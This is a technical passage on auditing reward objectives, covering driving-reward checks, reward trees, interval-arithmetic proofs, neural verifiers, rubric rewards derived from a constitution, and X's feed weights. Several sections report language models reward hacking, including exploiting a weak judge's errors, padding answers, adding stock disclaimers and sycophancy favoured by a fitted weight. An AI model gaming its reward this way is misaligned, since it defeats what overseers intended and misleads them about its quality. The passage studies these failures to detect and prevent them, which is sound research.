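Few studies give the same readers a symbolic objective and a neural one, and none of the experiments above does. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' black box was the same weighted sum with its weights hidden, and participants could learn how it behaved from ten practice apartments. Siu and colleagues' 45% is a poor result for temporal logic, but nobody knows how the same people would have done with a neural network that scored plans. They might have done worse with nothing to read, or better if they had tried out losing plans instead of trusting their interpretation of the text.

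Researchers could run a fair test with the heating objective, because its formula and its network compute the same function. They could plant the same fault in both, give one group of auditors the formula and another the network, and let both groups request as many scores as they like. Any difference in how often the groups found the fault would come from the notation. Both groups should also have to predict what a maximising system would do, because people can predict single scores well and still miss the policy that earns the highest total.

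## What checks an explicit formula permits

The strongest argument for symbolic objectives is that an auditor can calculate what an explicit formula rewards, and sometimes prove a claim about it for every possible input. People often misread short objectives, and these checks mean the auditor doesn't have to rely on reading alone.

### Eight checks on rewards for self-driving cars

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues devised eight checks for reward functions and applied them to 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars. They studied ten of these in detail, mostly by writing to the researchers.

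| Check | Sign of trouble | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | The reward pays for a way of driving instead of an outcome | 13 of 19 clearly used shaping |
| 2. Preference order | The reward prefers an outcome that people agree is worse | 7 of 9 preferred a crash to staying parked |
| 3. Risk tolerance | The reward accepts too high a risk | All 9 accepted far too many crashes |
| 4. Loopholes | Trained systems repeat bad behaviour that the reward encourages | No blatant case |
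| 5. Missing outcomes | The reward ignores something people want, such as a smooth ride | No count |
| 6. Redundant terms | Two terms measure the same outcome | No count |
| 7. Trial and error | Developers adjusted the reward until training went well | All 8 who described their process |
| 8. Incomplete description | The publication omits details such as when a trip ends | 9 of 10 |

A reward that fails any of the first four checks is faulty, while failing one of the last four is only a warning.

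The shaping terms included rewards for staying near the centre of the lane, overtaking and steering straight. These habits usually go with good driving, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Potential-based shaping would have left the best policy unchanged, but none of the eight shaped rewards that Knox and colleagues studied in detail had that guarantee.

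The second and third checks are calculations that compare the total reward for three trips: the car stays parked, crashes halfway, or arrives. A collision was impossible in one of the ten publications, which left nine for these checks.

Seven of the nine rewards gave a higher total for crashing than for staying parked. Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka's 2019 reward for driving round a roundabout, for example, gives up to 5 points every tenth of a second for speed and subtracts 10 for a collision, so about 0.2 seconds of driving can offset the penalty. On a 125-metre route, a car that crashes halfway scores 601.5 points, while one that stays parked until time runs out loses 50.

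### The crash risk a reward accepts

The other two rewards ranked the three trips correctly, so Knox and colleagues asked how much risk they would accept. One was Isele and colleagues' 2018 reward for crossing an intersection, which subtracts 0.01 every 0.2 seconds, subtracts 10 for a crash and adds 1 for arriving. If a crossing takes 4 seconds and the attempt ends after 20, the totals are:

| Trip | Time penalty | Outcome | Total |
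|---|---|---|---|
| Crash halfway | −0.1 | −10 | −10.1 |
| Stay parked | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Arrive | −0.2 | 1 | 0.8 |

If the car arrives with probability $p$ and otherwise crashes, driving earns $0.8p - 10.1(1-p)$ on average. This equals the −1 for staying parked when

$$p = \frac{-1 + 10.1}{0.8 + 10.1} = 0.835.$$

The reward therefore favours driving whenever the risk of a crash is below 16.5%. At that limit, the car crashes once for every five successful crossings, or about once every 110 metres.

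The strictest of the nine rewards allowed about one crash per kilometre. Knox and colleagues roughly estimate that drunk 16- and 17-year-olds in the United States crash about 2,000 times less often than that. Their printed calculation for this reward omits the speed-dependent part of the penalty from the crash total, which they give as −515.71. The formula gives about −2,342, which leads to the risk they state. Anyone with the formula can find and correct this kind of error in a few minutes.

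An auditor can also work backwards from an acceptable risk to the crash penalty it requires. If the penalty in the intersection reward is $C$, the highest crash risk the reward permits is $1.8/(C + 0.9)$. To limit this risk to one crash per million crossings, the penalty would have to be about 1.8 million instead of 10. A system still learning to drive might respond to such a penalty by never moving. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves.

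An auditor could do parts of this with a neural reward by scoring recordings of three trips and solving the same equation. But the auditor would need the full inputs for every moment of each trip, whereas Knox and colleagues needed only a few facts, such as how long each trip lasted and how it ended. A network also has no single crash penalty value that an auditor could solve for.

To do the calculation properly, an auditor needs to know when a trip ends as well as the formula. Without the 20-second limit, a car stuck behind a broken-down lorry would lose 0.05 points a second, and after 200 seconds it would have lost as much as in a crash. Only one of the ten publications gave all the necessary details. Knox and colleagues also added up rewards without discounting, although nearly all of the systems were trained with discounting.

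Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, found no other comprehensive method for validating driving rewards, but they object that parts of this one are impractical. They argue, for example, that nobody can check by hand whether a reward encourages any bad behaviour in a domain as complex as driving. They suggest automatic checks that use programs to generate dangerous traffic scenarios. Their objection is fair, because three hand-picked trips can reveal a fault without ruling out others.

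### Reward trees

An auditor can sometimes spot a missing outcome by looking at the structure of a learned reward. Kalra and Brown (2023), in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, trained decision trees as reward functions, using comparisons between pairs of runs and the Bradley-Terry model. At each decision node, the tree calculates a probability of going left or right, and each leaf at the end of a path holds a reward. The tree can produce a score in two ways:

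- The soft output averages the rewards of all the leaves, weighted by the probability of reaching each one.
- The hard output follows the most probable path and returns the reward of that leaf.

Only the hard output allows a reader to trace a score back to a few decisions.

The first test was CartPole, a simulation in which a cart must balance a pole while staying on a short track. The true reward gives 1 point for each step when the pole is within 12 degrees of upright and the cart is within 2.4 units of the centre. The training runs came from a cart that moved at random, so the pole nearly always fell long before the cart reached the edge. The comparisons therefore contained little information about the cart's position.

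Kalra and Brown trained a tree with three decision nodes and plotted how each node responded to the pole's angle and the cart's position. The nodes mostly used the angle, and none had a clear boundary at the edge of the track. The researchers then trained agents on the tree, on a neural reward and on the true reward, and measured their average true score out of 200:

| Reward used in training | Usual start | Start near the edge |
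|---|---|---|
| Tree, soft output | 190.9 | 8.8 |
| Tree, hard output | 200.0 | 7.7 |
| Neural network | 156.3 | 20.7 |
| True reward | 200.0 | 172.0 |

The agent trained on the hard output got a perfect score from the usual starting position, so an ordinary performance test would have missed the fault. Kalra and Brown could see the fault in the tree before training any agent, but they found the same fault in the neural reward only by training an agent and moving its starting position.

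The comparison makes the network look a little harder to audit than it is. The reward had only two inputs, so the researchers could have plotted the network's score against both in the same way, and the plot would probably have shown the missing boundary too. They also knew about the bias in their data beforehand, and they did not test whether other readers would notice the missing boundary.

Larger trees are harder to read. In a task with images of the digits 0 to 9, Kalra and Brown used trees with four levels of decisions and found it hard to tell exactly how they worked. For two Atari games, they put a small neural layer inside each decision node because the inputs were screen images. These trees don't base their decisions on named inputs, so they interpreted each node by looking at the screens it sent most confidently left and right.

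This still revealed faults. In Breakout, where the player breaks bricks with a ball, the tree rewarded screens with missing bricks instead of the moment when the ball hits one. In Beam Rider, a shooting game, it gave a high reward when a shot was about to hit an enemy, but none once the enemy was destroyed. The screen flashes yellow both when an enemy is destroyed and when the player loses a life, and the tree apparently did not distinguish the two events. Agents trained on these rewards moved to one side of the screen and stayed alive without firing. Agents trained on a neural reward did the same, but nobody had been able to predict this from the network.

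Readable outputs made the agents perform worse. These are the best results for each kind of reward, as the average score of the middle half of the runs:

| Game | Tree, hard output | Tree, soft output | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 16.6 | 29.3 | 48.9 |
| Beam Rider | 64.1 | 94.9 | 254.9 |

Kalra and Brown suspect that the hard output gives an agent too little guidance, because it changes only when a different leaf becomes the most probable. Developers who want better performance would use the soft output, but then an auditor who reads only the most probable path would not be reading the reward that trains the system.

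### Bounding the output over a range

Plots and sample trips cover only some inputs. Interval arithmetic covers a whole range at once by replacing each input with its lowest and highest values and carrying both through the formula. Take the heating formula, $R = -|T-20| - 0.5E$, with temperatures from 15 to 25 degrees and energy use from 0 to 4 kilowatt-hours:

1. $T - 20$ lies between −5 and 5.
2. $|T-20|$ lies between 0 and 5.
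3. $0.5E$ lies between 0 and 2.
4. $R$ therefore lies between $-5 - 2 = -7$ and 0.

This proves that every hour within those limits scores between −7 and 0. Both bounds are exact because each input appears only once in the formula.

When an input appears twice in a formula, interval arithmetic treats each appearance as if it could take a different value. Kronberger, de Franca and colleagues (2021), in *Shape-constrained Symbolic Regression*, give the simplest case, $x - x$, which is always zero. If $x$ lies between 15 and 25, interval arithmetic gives a range from −10 to 10. The chatbot reward $2x_1 + x_2 - 3x_1x_2$ has the same problem. When both inputs lie between 0 and 1, its true range is 0 to 2, but interval arithmetic gives −3 to 3. The computed range always contains the true one, so it never leads to a false proof, but it can be too wide to prove anything useful.

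The usual remedy is to split the input range into smaller pieces and bound the score on each one separately. Halving the range of each of the two chatbot inputs gives four pieces, and their combined bounds place the score between −1.5 and 2.5. Splitting further brings the bounds closer to the score's actual range.

### Proving that more is always better

The same method can prove that a reward is monotonic in an input, meaning that raising the input never lowers the score. This is true if the derivative is never negative. Suppose a reward depends on the share $x$ of an answer's facts that are correct:

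$$r = 2x^3 - 3x^2 + 3x.$$

The minus sign might make a reader worry that more correct facts sometimes lower the score. The derivative is $6x^2 - 6x + 3$, and for $x$ between 0 and 1 interval arithmetic gives a range from −3 to 9, which settles nothing. Splitting the range into three pieces gives:

| Range of $x$ | Lowest value of the bound on the derivative |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0 |
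| 0.75 to 1 | 0.375 |

The derivative is never negative on any piece, so the reward never falls as the share of correct facts rises. The three lines of arithmetic are a complete proof, which another auditor can check by hand. *Using Shape Constraints for Improving Symbolic Regression Models* (2021) warns that without such splitting, an overly wide bound may lead developers to reject a good formula.

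Developers can also build this requirement into the search. Kronberger and colleagues had two evolutionary algorithms check each candidate formula with interval arithmetic and penalise any that broke a stated rule, such as "the output must rise with this input". They tested the algorithms on 19 artificial and four real problems. Unlike the ordinary versions, both found formulas that obeyed the rules, but these formulas predicted new data less accurately. Polynomials fitted under the same rules predicted best but were much longer.

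### Checking a value formula

An auditor can test a value formula against the Bellman equation, the consistency condition behind the Bellman error. For the house with three states ($x$ = 0, 1 or 2), with its short reward and $\gamma = 0.5$, suppose someone proposes the formula

$$V = 1 + 1.5x - 0.5x^2.$$

| State | $V$ | Heat | Off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 1 | 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1 | 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 |
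| Mild | 2 | 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 | 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 |
| Warm | 2 | 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 | 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1 |

In every row, $V$ equals the larger of the two sums of reward and discounted next value, so the formula is exactly right. The auditor could check this without training or running a controller.

If the two sides differ, the difference limits how wrong the formula can be. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest difference in any state and $D$ the formula's largest error. The sums discount the next value, so their error is at most $\gamma D$. This means that $D \le \varepsilon + \gamma D$, and therefore

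$$D \le \frac{\varepsilon}{1 - \gamma}.$$

For the simpler formula $V = 1 + 0.5x$, the largest difference between the two sides of the equation is 0.5, so no value can be off by more than 1. The largest actual error is 0.5. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the limit on the error is 100 times the largest difference, so the formula has to satisfy the equation very closely to keep that limit small.

The auditor needs the largest error over all states, because a tiny error at sampled states can be misleading, as it was for Kubalík and colleagues' double pendulum. Interval arithmetic can cover the states between the samples. *Monotone Neural Policy Iteration for High-Dimensional First-Order Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman Equations* (2026) did this for a value function with 25 parameters and one space dimension. It split time into 20,000 cells and proved that the error was at most 0.000009. The proof was easier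 because the function's dependence on position had been fixed in advance.

Checking the Bellman equation also requires a model of the environment. Each row of the table uses the fact that heating a mild house makes it warm. An auditor who doesn't know how the house responds can't tell from the formula alone whether $V$ is right. The same check for a chatbot would need a model of how users reply.

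### What no program can always decide

Some questions about formulas have no general method of solution. In 1968, the mathematician Daniel Richardson studied expressions built from a variable, rational numbers, $\pi$ and $\ln 2$ using addition, subtraction, multiplication, sines, exponentials and absolute values. He proved that no program can decide, for every such expression, whether it is zero everywhere. So no program can always tell whether two reward formulas of this kind are the same function.

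This problem matters less for short rewards than it might seem, because polynomials don't have it, and repeatedly splitting a limited input range will usually prove a claim that holds with some margin. The number of pieces is a more common obstacle. Cutting each input's range into ten gives 100 pieces for two inputs but 10 billion for ten.

### What verifiers can prove about networks

Interval arithmetic works on networks too. For the same temperatures and energy use as before, the hidden units of the heating network have these ranges:

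- $h_1 = \max(0, 0.5T - 10)$ lies between 0 and 2.5.
- $h_2 = \max(0, 80 - 4T)$ lies between 0 and 20.
- $h_3 = \max(0, 2E)$ lies between 0 and 8.

The network's score, $-2h_1 - 0.25h_2 - 0.25h_3$, lies between −12 and 0, but the lower limit is too low because $h_1$ and $h_2$ can't both be positive. Splitting the temperatures at 20 degrees, an extra step that isn't necessary for the formula, gives the exact range of −7 to 0, which matches the formula's.

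The best verifiers for neural networks refine this approach by bounding the output and splitting the problem where the bounds are too loose. Richardson's result does not apply to a network that contains only weighted sums and $\max(0, \cdot)$ operations, and a program can settle many claims about such a network given enough time, though a large network can take enormously long.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report what the current tools can do. The main track had 3,373 claims to prove or refute. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Its results on four groups of networks, the second from a separate track, show the range:

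| Networks | Parameters | Claim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety functions for control systems | 1,000 to 4,000 | Two safety conditions hold in every state within set limits | 6 proved, 6 refuted, of 12 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | The output is monotonic | 50 of 50 refuted |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Tiny pixel changes don't alter the answer | 123 of 200 proved |
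| Large image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | Tiny pixel changes don't alter the answer | 18 of 18 proved |

The first row is the closest to an audit of an objective because its claims cover the whole range of states. Its networks come from *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2024), which calls exact verification of a neural value function's equation "almost impossible" because a network only approximates the solution. The paper's method instead proves two weaker conditions: that the states the function marks as safe respect the safety limits, and that the system never leaves those states.

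Developers can also prove that the equation nearly holds. In *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (2025), a solver searches for any state where a neural value function violates its equation by more than a set amount. If it finds one, the developers train the network further and search again, until the solver proves that no such state exists. *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural Network Solutions* (2026) shows how a limit on this violation limits how far the resulting controller falls short of the best one. Both methods need equations for how the system moves, just as the check on a formula does.

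Verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition, including the winner, gave at least one wrong answer or failed to support a claimed counterexample. The winner did so once. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 claims without such an error. Its developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. Another tool reported proofs for all 200 transformer claims, but that test contained few known counterexamples, so a false proof would be hard to detect. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require tools to produce proofs that others can check.

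Language models are even harder to verify. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tested whether GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, would keep predicting the same next word after very small changes to the numbers that represent its input. At one size of change, the method certified 20 of 50 examples. These certificates are weaker than proofs because they rely on a safety factor that the researchers checked only by sampling. The production reward models mentioned earlier are about 65 times larger than GPT-2.

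Proving something about a neural reward model is difficult partly because of the model's size and partly because a proof needs a precise claim. To prove that padding never raises the model's score, someone would first have to define padding for every possible text. With a formula such as $x_1 + 2x_2$, where $x_1$ is length and $x_2$ is the number of correct facts, padding means raising $x_1$ while $x_2$ stays the same. The derivative with respect to $x_1$ is 1, so padding always raises the score.

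## Short reward formulas built on neural scores

A formula like $x_1 + 2x_2$ is only useful if someone or something counts the correct facts in each answer. A chatbot in training produces too many answers for people to check, so developers usually have another language model, called the judge, do the counting. Anyone can read the resulting weighted sum, but its inputs come from a neural network.

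Developers call this a rubric reward, and they build one in four steps:

1. They write criteria in plain language, such as "overstates its certainty", each with a scale.
2. The judge scores each response on every criterion.
3. They set the weights by hand, or fit them to a record of which responses people or models preferred.
4. They train the chatbot to produce responses with a high weighted sum.

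For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, the reward is

$$r(x,y) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \beta_j\,\phi_j(x,y),$$

where $\phi_j$ is the judge's score on criterion $j$ and $\beta_j$ is its weight. If accuracy has a weight of 2 and overstated certainty a weight of −3, a response that scores 4 on the former and 1 on the latter earns $8 - 3 = 5$. An auditor can check that sum at a glance, but checking the 4 means finding out how the judge arrived at it.

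Rule-based rewards, introduced in 2024, applied this idea to safety training. Developers wrote rules in ordinary language, and a language model judged whether a response followed them. Later systems have many more criteria.

### From a constitution to 89 weights

Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, started from Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models, a long document about how Claude should behave. They had Claude Opus 4.7 turn it into 329 criteria, which they revised over several rounds. Each criterion had to cover a single behaviour, and a higher score always had to mean more of it. Harsh feedback and overly gentle feedback are therefore separate criteria, not two ends of one scale. This makes the sign of a weight much easier to interpret.

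Only 89 of the criteria entered the reward, and the other 240 in effect have a weight of zero. Most of those 240 hardly varied across the test conversations, so they could not have helped explain why one response ranked above another. Someone who had read the constitution but not the list of 89 would overestimate what the reward covers.

The researchers tested three models whose parameters anyone can download: Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B. Each model acted as its own judge. It scored a pool of candidate responses on the 89 criteria. Then, with the whole constitution in front of it, it ranked the same candidates by picking the best, removing it and picking again. The fit assumes that the probability of picking response $y$ from the remaining candidates is

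$$P(y) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{r(x,y')}}.$$

With two candidates, this is the Bradley-Terry model, and the fit works in the same way, using about 800 rankings for each model.

### A weight with the wrong sign

The constitution discourages sycophancy, but the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive for Gemma, near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. Gemma's formula would therefore have given a higher score to the more sycophantic of two responses that were equal on everything else. Gaebler and colleagues could see this from the sign of the weight before training anything on the formula.

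This is good evidence that an explicit formula can help an auditor of language models, but the sign may depend on the sample because many of the 89 scores overlap. Each model also did both the scoring and the ranking, so we can't tell from the three signs whether the models disagreed about which responses were best or about what counts as sycophancy. Refitting the weights to resampled rankings would show how stable the signs are, and having the models score each other's candidates would help separate the two explanations.

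To correct the incentive, the researchers subtracted a penalty from the fitted reward:

$$r' = r - \beta\,\sigma\,(g_{\text{toward}} + g_{\text{away}}).$$

$g_{\text{toward}}$ is the judge's score for how far a response bends towards what the user wants to hear, and $g_{\text{away}}$ is its score for how far the response bends the other way. Without $g_{\text{away}}$, a response could avoid the penalty by contradicting the user for no reason. $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the original reward across the candidates, so $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty relative to ordinary differences in reward. For each prompt, they picked the candidate with the highest $r'$ and trained the model to imitate these responses.

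In the test, each trained model gave the same text two ratings out of five, one after the user claimed to like it and one after the user claimed to dislike it. Larger penalties substantially reduced the gap between the two ratings in all three models. This held even for arguments, although the training texts were all poems and mathematical solutions. Some of the gap remained, partly because a sycophantic response can still win if the judge gives it too low a sycophancy score.

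The penalty also worked on Qwen and GPT-OSS, whose weights had not been positive. The experiment therefore shows that changing this part of the formula changes behaviour, but not that the positive weight would have made Gemma more sycophantic.

A more general remedy is to fix the sign of each weight in advance, positive for desirable behaviours and negative for undesirable ones. The rankings then determine only how much each criterion counts. This version gave similar results, and an auditor can quickly confirm that every sign is right.

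### Turning one weight at a time

Gaebler and colleagues also changed weights that had nothing wrong with them, to test whether the models' behaviour would change. They raised the weight on conservative arguments and lowered the weight on liberal ones by the same amount. All three models moved towards conservative positions, including on topics they had not been trained on, such as abortion and guns. Gemma and Qwen covered at least the whole range of political lean among the existing models in the comparison.

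In another experiment, they raised the weights on four helpfulness criteria and left the weights on all the harm criteria unchanged. The models became more helpful but also more harmful. An auditor would not have expected this from the names of the four criteria, which include "care grounded in the user's situation" and "treating the user as an intelligent adult". The researchers chose prompts on which the more helpful response was less safe, so the size of the effect may not carry over to ordinary conversations. But the example shows why an auditor should check a weight's effect on the prompts that matter as well as read its label.

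The political and helpfulness weights worked largely independently. The main exception was that rewarding helpfulness more strongly also made some models' responses more liberal.

### A bias the formula cannot express

A short list of inputs also limits what a reward can learn from bad data. The researchers asked each model to recommend one of two jobs to a person. Women made up at least 90% of the workers in one job and at most 10% in the other. The researchers then flipped a growing share of the choices in the preference data to match gender stereotypes, and fitted both rubric rewards and neural reward models to the corrupted data.

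Language models trained with the neural rewards made many more stereotyped recommendations as the corruption increased, while those trained with the rubric rewards hardly changed. The rubric has a criterion for whether a response would differ if the person's gender were unknown, but it doesn't record which gender benefits. A weight on this criterion can reward or punish unequal treatment in general but can't favour women for nursing and men for plumbing.

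The comparison was not quite even, because the neural models learned from 400 preference pairs about jobs, while the rubric rewards learned from 200 of these and about 600 uncorrupted rankings on other subjects. Missing inputs are still a convincing explanation, because the bias had almost no way into the formula. But limiting the inputs also keeps out legitimate preferences that the criteria don't describe, and these can matter a lot, as Spangher and colleagues found when they predicted votes on short stories.

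### Explicit but not compact

A weighted sum of 89 scores has 355 nodes by the usual count, compared with nine for the heating formula. An auditor can read any weight, sort the list and look for wrong signs, but keeping the whole objective in mind is much harder. Each criterion also has a definition, a scale, grading notes and usually worked examples, all of which affect the score. The heating formula's inputs come only from a thermometer and an energy meter.

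The formula gave plausible rankings. On prompts where helpfulness conflicts with safety, Gemma's and Qwen's versions agreed with five neural reward models about as closely as those models agreed with one another. GPT-OSS's version agreed less, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.45, and agreement was also lower on the other tasks. Gaebler and colleagues point out that close agreement is not necessarily good, because neural reward models can favour sycophancy.

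The concept-bottleneck reward model of Laguna and colleagues is shorter, with only ten concepts, among them helpfulness, correctness, verbosity and honesty. Its reward is

$$r(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{10} w_k(x)\,c_k(x,y).$$

One neural network estimates the concept scores $c_k$ from the prompt and the response, and another computes the weights $w_k$ from the prompt. Varying the weights is sensible, since safety should count for more in a question about medicines than in a request for a limerick. But the auditor then has a different set of ten weights for every prompt, and would have to test the network that produces them to find out whether honesty ever gets a negative weight.

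### When a score measures more than its name

Even if the weights are fixed, the meaning of an input can change while the formula stays the same. Suppose a reward has just two concepts:

$$r = 2\,(\text{helpfulness}) + (\text{correctness}).$$

The developers train the network that produces these scores to match people's labels for each concept and also to predict which response people prefer. If people like long answers, the network can predict their preferences better by adding something for length to one of the scores. If it adds $0.5L$ to helpfulness, where $L$ is the length of the answer, the reward becomes

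$$r = 2\,(\text{true helpfulness}) + L + (\text{correctness}).$$

The printed formula is unchanged and doesn't mention length, but every extra unit of length now earns a point. Researchers call this concept leakage. Laguna and colleagues' training method could allow it, because the method weights predicting the preferences as heavily as matching the concept labels.

They also found that, inside language models that had probably seen the same dataset before, the ten concepts were strongly correlated, and training on concept labels brought no improvement. A reader can't treat these models' concept scores as ten separate measurements.

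A judge that only follows written instructions can also measure the wrong thing. Gaebler and colleagues' first criterion for sycophancy was based on features such as praise, which may be deserved. In their replacement, the judge removes the user's opinion from the prompt, gets a new response from the model and scores how far the original verdict differs from the new one. Both versions could appear in the formula as "sycophancy", but a negative weight on the first would have discouraged honest compliments.

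An auditor can test for such problems by changing one feature of a response and scoring it again. If padding an answer with empty sentences raises its helpfulness score, the formula rewards length, whatever its terms are called. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) instead plant known biases in a judge and observe when a model in training begins to exploit them, so researchers can test detection methods against a known answer.

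### What training does to a rubric

Gaebler and colleagues used the reward only to choose among existing responses, so the models could not search for new ones that would fool the judge. The researchers say that stronger optimisation might lead to reward hacking, and they warn that training pressure may shift to behaviours that the rubric omits.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied what happens when a model does get that chance. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. A judge answered yes or no for each criterion, and the reward was the share of the total weight that the response earned:

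$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k\,g_k}{\sum_k w_k},$$

where $g_k$ is 1 for yes and 0 for no. They trained some models with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and others with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. During training, they regularly took the criteria that the judge had newly marked as satisfied and asked a panel of three stronger models to check them. They counted a credit as wrong only if all three rejected it.

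| Training judge | Subject | Agreement with panel before training | Share of new credits that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 83% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 76% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92% | 15–21% throughout |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92% | 19–28% throughout |

An auditor who tested the judge, GPT-4o-mini, before training would have found it right about four times in five. By the end of training, most of the new credits it gave were wrong, because training favours responses that benefit from its mistakes. Larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same pattern on the medical questions.

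The judges often gave credit for less than a criterion required. In a third of the 53,447 cases where they wrongly gave credit, the criterion required two things and the response contained only one. For example, a criterion might require a response to state that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass during pregnancy, and the judge might accept a response that states only that plasma volume rises. The judges also commonly credited claims that a response only implied, or accepted anything on roughly the right topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the types of error occurred in nearly the same proportions.

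### A correct judge and an incomplete rubric

Using a stronger judge did not solve the whole problem. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model on medical questions with that judge, then had the panel compare it with the original model. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without them. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's responses gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness, 0.85 for factual correctness and 1.02 for overall quality.

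The likely reason is in the weights. Criteria that reward a response for containing something made up 90.2% of the total, while criteria that check for errors or unwanted content made up only 8.6%. The effect is easy to reproduce with an invented rubric for a question about a painkiller:

| Criterion | Weight | Short, correct answer | Long answer with a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the maximum dose | 5 | Yes | Yes |
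| Advises seeing a doctor | 3 | No | Yes |
| Contains no false claims | 2 | Yes | No |
| Reward | | 0.7 | 0.8 |

The worse answer scores higher here even though the judge has made no mistakes. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) notes that a chatbot can satisfy criteria like the one about seeing a doctor by adding a stock disclaimer, without any real reasoning about safety.

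Mahmoud and colleagues call this evidence correlational. They didn't change the balance of the weights to see whether quality recovered, their panel consists of language models, and they ran each training configuration only once. Still, an auditor could have found the imbalance before training by adding up the weights, which would be impossible with a neural reward model.

Reading the complete objective would be much harder. The rubrics they examined had about 26 criteria per prompt, and the medical training set had 12,519 prompts. At that rate, the objective has more than 300,000 criteria, although each formula in it is short.

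Other researchers have tried to make rubrics harder to exploit. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), scores from the training judge and a stronger judge also rose together and then diverged. To counter this, the researchers left out a random part of each rubric at every training step. Leaving out 30–50% of the criteria worked best. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training starts. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes DR Tulu, a system that adds rules against new exploits as they appear. The new rules may well improve the reward, but they also change the rubric the model trains on, so an auditor who approved the original would have to review the new version.

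### The weights behind a social media feed

The social network X, formerly Twitter, uses a formula of this kind on a very large scale. To fill the "For You" feed, a neural network predicts how likely a user is to like a post, reply to it, report it and so on. X (2026) describes the final score as a weighted combination of these predictions:

$$S = \sum_a w_a\,P(a),$$

where $P(a)$ is the predicted probability of action $a$. The feed favours posts with high scores.

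The code X released in January 2026 did not appear to include the weights, according to the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*. X added them on 13 August, according to Antipov's *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026). Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, said outsiders could run some of the systems themselves, including the ranker, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*.

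Outsiders soon put the weights to use. Mick, in *X AI Algorithm Update*, a post by a user who reads each release with help from Claude, lists these values from the latest code:

| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Like | 0.708 |
| Follow the author | 4 |
| Copy the link | 20 |
| Block the author | −31.2 |
| Mark "not interested" | −55.72 |
| Report | −234 |

A reader can work out from this table that a 1% chance of "not interested" cancels out a 79% chance of a like, which nobody could have guessed from using the site.

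The weights go out of date quickly. Mick finds that the weight on "not interested" has changed four times since August, when it was −43.2. Antipov's headline puts copying a link at 40 times the value of a like, but by Mick's figures it is now about 28 times. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* gave the same warning about the weights Twitter published in 2023, because platforms adjust them frequently.

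Outsiders also can't confirm from the code alone that the live site runs it as published. Mick found new code that removes the points for predicted replies from posts written to attract replies, but the public release lacks the final switch, so he could only guess that the rule was active.

The weights also don't show what the neural network has learned to predict, or why. A Stanford-led study, described in Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), found that the feed wrongly treats outrage as interest. The researchers had to study what the feed showed people to establish this, because the table gives delighted and furious replies the same weight.

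## What auditors can do with neural reward models

Many reward models have no formula to read, so auditors have to experiment on them. Some methods need only the scores a model outputs, while others need access to the network's internal numbers.

### High accuracy and the wrong cue

Developers usually check a reward model on comparisons it hasn't seen, counting how often it gives the higher score to the option the judge chose. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, showed how little this check can reveal. They trained small neural rewards for three simulated robot tasks, each on 52,326 comparisons between runs, and then trained robots on them:

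| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a patient | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, nearly all the training runs brought the spoon towards the mouth from the front. The learned reward therefore relied on the signed distance to the mouth, which keeps falling as the spoon moves past it and behind the head. The reward gave the robot that had learned the wrong behaviour an average of 277 points and a robot that fed the patient properly only 124, so the fault lay in the reward rather than the robot's training.

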